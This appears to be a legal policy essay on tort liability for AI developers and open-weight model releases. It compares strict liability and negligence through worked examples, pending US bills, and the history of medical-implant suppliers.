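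Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that state tort law could already hold AI companies accountable, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of the other Republicans on the panel put more weight on competing with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The day before the hearing, President Trump had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI executives, which he called "morally binding" but which an injured person could not sue to enforce.

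A week later Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to Targeted News Service. Nicholas Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, for Semafor, that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The hospital's patient is such a third party, since she never used the model that injured her.

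### The overdose under the three liability bills

The table assumes that a US cloud company published the base model for free, that the model already confused milligrams with micrograms, and that the hobbyist's fine-tuning left the error in place. The start-up runs his variant without retraining it.

| Defendant | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill | Maryland HB 712 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Strictly liable if the error made the model unreasonably dangerous; the same would apply to a university | A manufacturer if the model is "frontier"; liable under the state's own rules on defects | Liable only if careless and a practical safer design existed |
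| Hobbyist who fine-tuned it | Probably strictly liable as a developer, though he charged nothing | Probably a manufacturer, but could argue that he did not supply it commercially | Liable only if he changed it substantially and was careless |
| Host that only stores the files | Probably not covered | Covered as a distributor, but Section 230 probably protects it | Probably not covered |
| Start-up selling the app | Probably strictly liable for its app; also stands in for a developer the patient cannot reach | Shares liability as a deployer if its conduct helped cause the injury | Probably not liable under the bill, but existing law still applies |

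## How liability would change decisions to release

The AI LEAD Act would make a developer strictly liable for a defective model even if it gave the model away. A developer that charges nothing for its weights and cannot make them safe enough may then decide not to release them.

### A release that mostly benefits other people

Suppose publishing a model would earn a developer $10 million, mainly through extra sales of server time, and would be worth $200 million to everyone else. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model causes a disaster costing $4 billion, so the expected harm is $40 million. The developer could spend $2 million to run more tests and fix the problems it finds. That would cut the chance of disaster to 0.75 per cent and the expected harm to $30 million.

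| Expected gain or loss | No release | Release without care | Release with care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, including the developer | $0 | $170 million | $178 million |
| Developer under strict liability | $0 | −$30 million | −$22 million |
| Developer under negligence | $0 | −$30 million | $8 million |

Society does best if the developer takes care and publishes the model. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for a disaster even if it was careful, so it expects to lose $22 million on a careful release. It therefore keeps the model to itself, and society forgoes $178 million. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Learned Hand's formula treats it as careless to skip $2 million of tests that would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so the developer pays for the tests, publishes the model and keeps $8 million.

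Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes those who carry out an activity pay for all the harm it causes, even when most of the benefits go to other people. He thinks general-purpose models are especially likely to benefit people who pay nothing for them. Free release is the extreme case, since a company that sells access to its model can charge for some of the benefits.

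The table exaggerates the effect of strict *products* liability, which covers only harm caused by a defect. In a state that judges designs by risk and utility, a developer that ran the tests and made the corrections may not have a defective model, so its position is close to the negligence row. The strict row better describes liability for a poisoned file, or liability under the AI LEAD Act if courts do not require claimants to show a safer design.

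Liability also affects which questions a published model will answer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse too often, and people with ordinary questions will get no help.

Defenders of strict liability reply that an activity should cover the cost of the harm it causes. An English judge wrote in 1880 that if the profits from a dangerous machine cannot cover the damage it does, the public is better off without the machine. Ramakrishnan answers that this argument relies too heavily on markets, because liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

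A better reply, from the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell and from Gabriel Weil, is to keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits of release. If the government paid the developer $200 million for the benefits its release brings to others, a careful release would earn it $178 million, the same amount society gains. Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could estimate the benefits of a technology with so many uses. He adds that a general subsidy would not change the model's answers to the dosing question, because each risky answer would still cost the developer money. Both objections are persuasive, and no such subsidy is expected.

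### When the developer cannot pay

Now suppose the developer has only $100 million, so a disaster would bankrupt it before it could pay the full $4 billion. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $1 million in damages without the extra tests and $750,000 with them. The tests would cost $2 million and save only $250,000, so the developer publishes the model without them and expects to make $9 million. Strict liability therefore lets the poorer developer release the model without the tests, although it would stop a richer one from releasing it even with them.

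Negligence does no better with these figures. Taking care would remove the developer's liability altogether, but that is worth only $1 million to it, half of what the care costs. Negligence has the advantage when the developer is somewhat richer. If its assets are *A*, care pays for itself under negligence when

0.01 × *A* > $2 million, or *A* > $200 million,

and under strict liability only when

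0.0025 × *A* > $2 million, or *A* > $800 million.

| Developer's assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Releases without care | Releases without care |
| $500 million | Releases without care | Releases with care |
| $900 million | Releases with care | Releases with care |
| $5 billion | Does not release | Releases with care |

Ramakrishnan makes the same argument with larger sums. Under strict liability, a company with less than $1 trillion has no reason to choose a release that might do $1 trillion of damage over a more profitable one that might do $5 trillion, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, taking precautions might still save the company. He thinks this would also help the company's lawyers argue for good testing, because they could tell executives that it offers some protection against ruin.

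This advantage depends on how courts treat causation. In the example, the extra tests would have prevented only one disaster in four. A claimant who must prove that skipping the tests *probably* caused the disaster would lose, so the careless developer would pay nothing. Negligence would then give no developer, large or small, a reason to take care. The table's results hold only if courts relax that burden, as the Second Circuit did in *Zuchowicz*.

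### When the release does little for anyone else

Strict liability gives the better result when a model brings little benefit to people other than its developer. Suppose those benefits are worth $5 million instead of $200 million, and the developer can again pay for a disaster. On these figures, a careful release is worthwhile only if it brings other people more than $22 million, so even a careful release leaves society $17 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer still expects to lose $22 million, so it does not publish. Under negligence, it may spend $2 million on care, publish the model and keep $8 million, while other people bear $30 million of expected harm.

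A court could prevent the harmful release if it could find that publishing the model was itself careless. Weil argues that negligence law does not allow that finding, because negligence depends on whether a person carried out an activity carefully, not on whether the activity was worth the risk. For example, a truck driver who takes a long route for the scenery endangers more pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for it.

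Ramakrishnan replies that people accept the ordinary risks of driving but do not accept the release of a dangerous model in the same way. He quotes a British judge, Lord Reid, who said in 1951 that if nobody can play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, nobody should play there at all. Ramakrishnan is right that a jury could condemn a release on this basis, but it would have to judge what the model is worth to everyone who might download it. That is much the same estimate he doubts a subsidy agency could make. The jury's task is somewhat easier because it only has to decide whether the benefits exceed the harm, not by how much. Even so, a developer with a borderline model could not predict the verdict.

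### What happened to medical implants

The closest historical evidence comes from suppliers of materials for medical implants. According to Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits over Vitek's jaw implants, which contained DuPont's Teflon. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, compared with total revenue of a few thousand dollars from the implants.

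DuPont then refused to sell materials to makers of any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying them in 1992. In an industry survey from the period, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others required buyers to cover any liability and prove they had enough insurance to do so. Suppliers lost little by leaving, because implants brought in a tiny fraction of what they earned from industries such as cars and textiles.

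Galasso and Luo used patents to measure how this affected the development of new implants. The US patent office sorts medical-device patents into about 2,700 narrow categories. The two economists counted a category as an implant category if at least 80 per cent of its patents contained words associated with implants. They then compared how patenting changed in those categories and in other device categories after Vitek's bankruptcy in 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants, since the failure of those products could itself have discouraged inventors.

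From 1990 to 1995, the average implant category produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected if it had kept pace with the other categories, a decline of about 36 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap grew as more suppliers withdrew. Patenting by American implant firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. This helps to rule out patients' fear of implants as the explanation, since that would have affected foreign firms too. The suppliers' own patenting of new polymers did not fall significantly. Galasso and Luo (2022) report the same pattern in the published version of the study.

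In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers of raw materials from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the Act's effect. Patenting did not overshoot afterwards, which suggests that firms had lost inventions rather than just postponed them. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused.

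Liability does not usually seem to suppress innovation. Two earlier studies found that greater liability risk was, on average, associated with more research spending and more patents, partly because firms invest in making products safer. Galasso and Luo's later study of lawsuits against device makers themselves, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found no slowdown in the firms' patenting and some evidence that litigation led them to develop safer devices. The damage in the 1990s came from a particular arrangement, in which large suppliers earned almost nothing from the customers who exposed them to lawsuits.

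### How far models resemble Teflon

Like DuPont, a cloud company that publishes a model supplies a general-purpose input, earns little or nothing from any one start-up, and has far more money than the start-ups that patients would otherwise sue. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where large suppliers might withdraw, because many downstream firms are small and may go bankrupt when sued. DuPont's experience also suggests that a good defence at trial is not enough to keep a supplier in the market. The developer in the first example expected to make $8 million from a careful release under negligence, so it would not publish if it expected to spend more than that on lawsuits, even if it would win them all.

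DuPont could stop selling Teflon to implant makers and still sell it for pipes, but a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot keep them from medical start-ups. The licence can forbid medical use, but the file will still work for anyone who ignores the licence. To be sure of avoiding medical claims, the developer would have to withhold the model from translators and programmers as well, so more people could lose out than when the polymer suppliers left the implant market.

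Start-ups can replace a model more easily than implant makers could replace a polymer. An industry representative told a Senate hearing in 1994 that implant makers had no alternative supplier in many cases. A start-up can keep using an older model it has already downloaded, choose another developer's weights or pay for access to a hosted model.

DuPont's Teflon was also sound, and Vitek was wrong to use it in implants. But patients benefit if liability discourages a developer from publishing a model that confuses milligrams with micrograms. The history of implants therefore supports protecting developers whose sound models other people misuse, but it does little to support exempting base models altogether.

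### Closing, staging and restructuring

A developer facing strict liability might keep its weights private and sell access. Suppose that in the original example, selling access would earn the developer $9 million, be worth $40 million to others, and carry a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster after the same $2 million of spending on care. Under negligence the developer publishes, because it expects to make $8 million by publishing and $7 million by selling access. Under strict liability it sells access, because it expects to make $3 million that way and to lose $22 million by publishing. Society gets $43 million instead of $178 million, which is a large loss but a smaller one than if the developer had abandoned the model.

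Present law gives developers some incentive to publish a model for download rather than sell access to it. A developer that sells access is plainly a commercial supplier, and it has logs that could help a victim prove causation. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, calls it a paradox that the most irreversible kind of openness "may carry the least legal risk". The AI LEAD Act would weaken this incentive, but developers would still lack logs of how downloaded models were used.

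Staged release is a compromise in which a developer might give the weights to selected researchers, offer everybody else access through its own servers, and publish the weights later if testing goes well. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest version of a language model and withheld the larger ones because it feared misuse. Staging is a valuable precaution for open weights because the developer can correct problems that early users find before it publishes them. It is also good evidence of reasonable care. But staging stops helping once the weights are public, whether the developer publishes them or an early recipient leaks them.

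A company might also ask a non-profit foundation to publish its model, hoping that the release would not count as commercial. A court could still hold the company liable if the foundation's releases promote the company's sales. If the arrangement does shield the company from liability, it could make the public less safe, because a foundation with $1 million has even less to lose from a disaster than the developer with $100 million. Victims would also collect less.

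Developers can reduce their risk of liability without changing the release by staying out of the design of products that other companies build on their models. The component-parts doctrine favours suppliers that do so, as did the 1998 Act. A cautious developer would therefore refuse to help a medical start-up tune or test its app. That could be dangerous, because the developer's engineers may know better than anyone where the model fails. A sensible rule would let them warn the start-up and help it test without making the developer liable for the whole app.

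### Insurance and moving abroad

Insurance would spread the cost of a disaster, but somebody would have to pay the premium. In the original example, if the risk is for a single year, cover for the full $4 billion would cost at least $30 million that year even if the developer took care, and the developer earns only $10 million. Ramakrishnan also thinks the risks are hard to insure, because nobody can foresee all the ways people might misuse or modify a general-purpose model. The polymer suppliers could require their customers to carry insurance, but a developer whose users download its files anonymously cannot check whether they are insured.

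Legislators could require developers to insure before they publish. The developer with only $100 million could then no longer ignore the losses it couldn't pay. But under strict liability, the premium would also stop the careful release that benefits society, because the developer still wouldn't be compensated for those benefits.

Strict liability in the United States might also move open release abroad. A company could publish from another country, or stop publishing and leave open release to foreign competitors that American patients would struggle to sue. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that Chinese open models would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model within eighteen months. If criminals can download an equally capable foreign model, an American developer prevents little harm by withholding its own. This is a reason to judge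 a release by the danger it adds, which negligence and risk-utility tests allow. A developer shouldn't be able to use this argument if its model was the first to make an attack possible.

### Testing less

The most worrying response to liability would be for developers to test their models less. Test results that reveal a danger can help a claimant prove causation. They can also show that the developer knew of the risk, which may lead a jury to award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that companies selling toxic substances have faced the same temptation to avoid testing. Regulators often make those companies test and report, but he sees no comparable regime for AI development.

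Switching to strict liability would not solve this. A claimant would no longer need to prove carelessness, but the developer's records could still help her prove causation and win a larger award. The developer would also lose a defense it has under negligence, where it can use thorough tests to show that it took care.

The temptation to skip tests is weaker for open weights in one respect, because anyone with a copy of the model can find the flaws a test would have revealed. But skipping a test still lets the developer say it did not know about a flaw when it published the model. Courts can reduce that advantage by treating the failure to run an obvious test as careless in itself.

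### Have lawsuits already changed releases?

Developers have changed their release policies in recent years, but the reasons they give in public have mostly been about misuse and competition. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had championed open models, wrote in July 2025 that it would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the passage Nobel and colleagues quote, he mentioned the need to mitigate risks but not lawsuits. OpenAI, by contrast, released an open-weight model the following month, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its closed approach might have put it on the wrong side of history.

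In 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, access to a powerful model before releasing it more widely, explaining that people could misuse such a model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity. The model was not open-weight, so the decision shows how a developer thinks about staging a release, not about publishing weights.

Companies' public statements are weak evidence of whether liability affects their release decisions, because a company that admits it fears lawsuits may encourage them. Internal records from a future lawsuit would be better evidence of whether legal advice had changed a release. The first large wave of chatbot suits concerns hosted models, so a developer could learn little from them about its exposure for a free download.

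### Negligence, with regulation before release

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to be the main form of liability for AI developers. Negligence covers harm that involves no commercial distribution, such as when a thief steals badly protected weights. It also gives claimants a reason to investigate and publicise a company's conduct, and some studies have found that bad publicity deters companies more than damages do. He is open to strict liability for extreme malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. Such malfunctions are already strong evidence of carelessness, so he thinks strict liability for them would do little to discourage careful developers.

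Weil and others have defended a strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan objects that courts usually apply such rules to people who carry out dangerous activities, not to those who supply the equipment. He also doubts that legislators could define the capabilities, since an ability such as finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair the software. The second objection is strong for software but weaker for a model that can design a new pathogen, because that ability has far fewer innocent users. A legislature could write a narrow rule for such models, although the developer might still be unable to pay for a resulting disaster.

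He does not think any kind of liability is enough. Liability does little to deter disasters that a company could never pay for, and it discourages the research needed to understand them. One of his suggestions is to impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harms or to hire independent evaluators. But he concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must let officials or independent experts check their work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

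The case for checks before release is stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer cannot correct copies people have already downloaded. But a regulator may be as reluctant to approve a release as a strictly liable developer is to make one, because the public will blame officials for a disaster they allowed and rarely thank them for the benefits of a free model. A law that creates a regulator should therefore require it to consider those benefits and to give reasons when it blocks a release.

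### Equal treatment and safe harbours

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from rules that apply to everyone else. Atkinson is a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models. He disputes claims that open models disperse the power of large companies or benefit society more than closed ones. He also rejects the defence that a developer cannot comply because it has lost control of its files, arguing that difficulty does not excuse non-compliance.

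His article mostly concerns copyright, privacy and contracts, but the principle also applies to injuries. The principle would not by itself make hobbyists strictly liable. Strict liability requires commercial distribution for every kind of product, so exempting hobbyists on that ground does not give open models special treatment.

Atkinson would create a safe harbour, meaning a protection from liability for those who meet set conditions, for scientific research. An institution would qualify if:

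- it is a non-profit organisation;
- its main purpose is research and not product development;
- it releases its work for non-commercial use only, under licences that apply the same terms to later versions; and
- it gives access only to verified researchers.

Others could ask a democratic body for an exemption. The last condition would exclude open-weight models from the safe harbour, because anyone can download them. The safe harbour would protect a university that shares weights with other laboratories, which is a form of staged release. That makes it a reasonable rule for unusually dangerous models, but it would not protect a university that publishes a harmless translation model for anyone to use.

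Nobel and colleagues would make liability depend on which part of the system a developer opens. Publishing test results, system prompts and documentation helps outsiders find problems, but it also gives claimants written evidence. They would protect such transparency while penalising the reckless release of dangerous weights or data. They also suggest that users of open models might have a duty to read the documentation and known warnings first, with stricter duties for riskier uses. They warn that small teams cannot afford litigation, so a rule without these distinctions could drive out all but the largest companies.

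The proposal directly addresses developers' temptation to test less, but the protection it gives them has to be narrow. Suppose a developer finds that its model confuses milligrams with micrograms in 3 per cent of tests, and publishes the result. A court could refuse to treat the publication as grounds for punitive damages while still letting an injured patient use it to prove the defect. A developer that hid the result should get no protection. The proposal is less helpful in deciding which weights are too dangerous to publish, and it is offered as an agenda for research rather than a finished rule.

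### The case for protecting open release

Supporters of open release emphasise benefits that a developer cannot charge for. Published weights can help researchers, smaller firms and people who defend computer systems. The US government's cybersecurity agency wrote in 2024 that most security experts think open security tools do more good for defenders than harm in attackers' hands. Ramakrishnan cites this view but regards how AI models affect that balance as an open question.

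Some defenders also fear rules that no open release could satisfy. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have imposed duties that continued after release. Nobel and colleagues explain that developers of the most powerful open models could not have met those duties, because they cannot update other people's copies or stop others from misusing them. This is a good reason to base duties on what a developer can do before releasing a model.

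Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, went further in June 2024 and argued that liability should attach only to specific applications that meet customers' needs, not to base models. His rule would rightly hold a start-up liable if it set a model to leave out its usual warnings. But it would also excuse a developer whose base model confuses milligrams with micrograms, even though that developer could have found the error once, before thousands of people copied the model.
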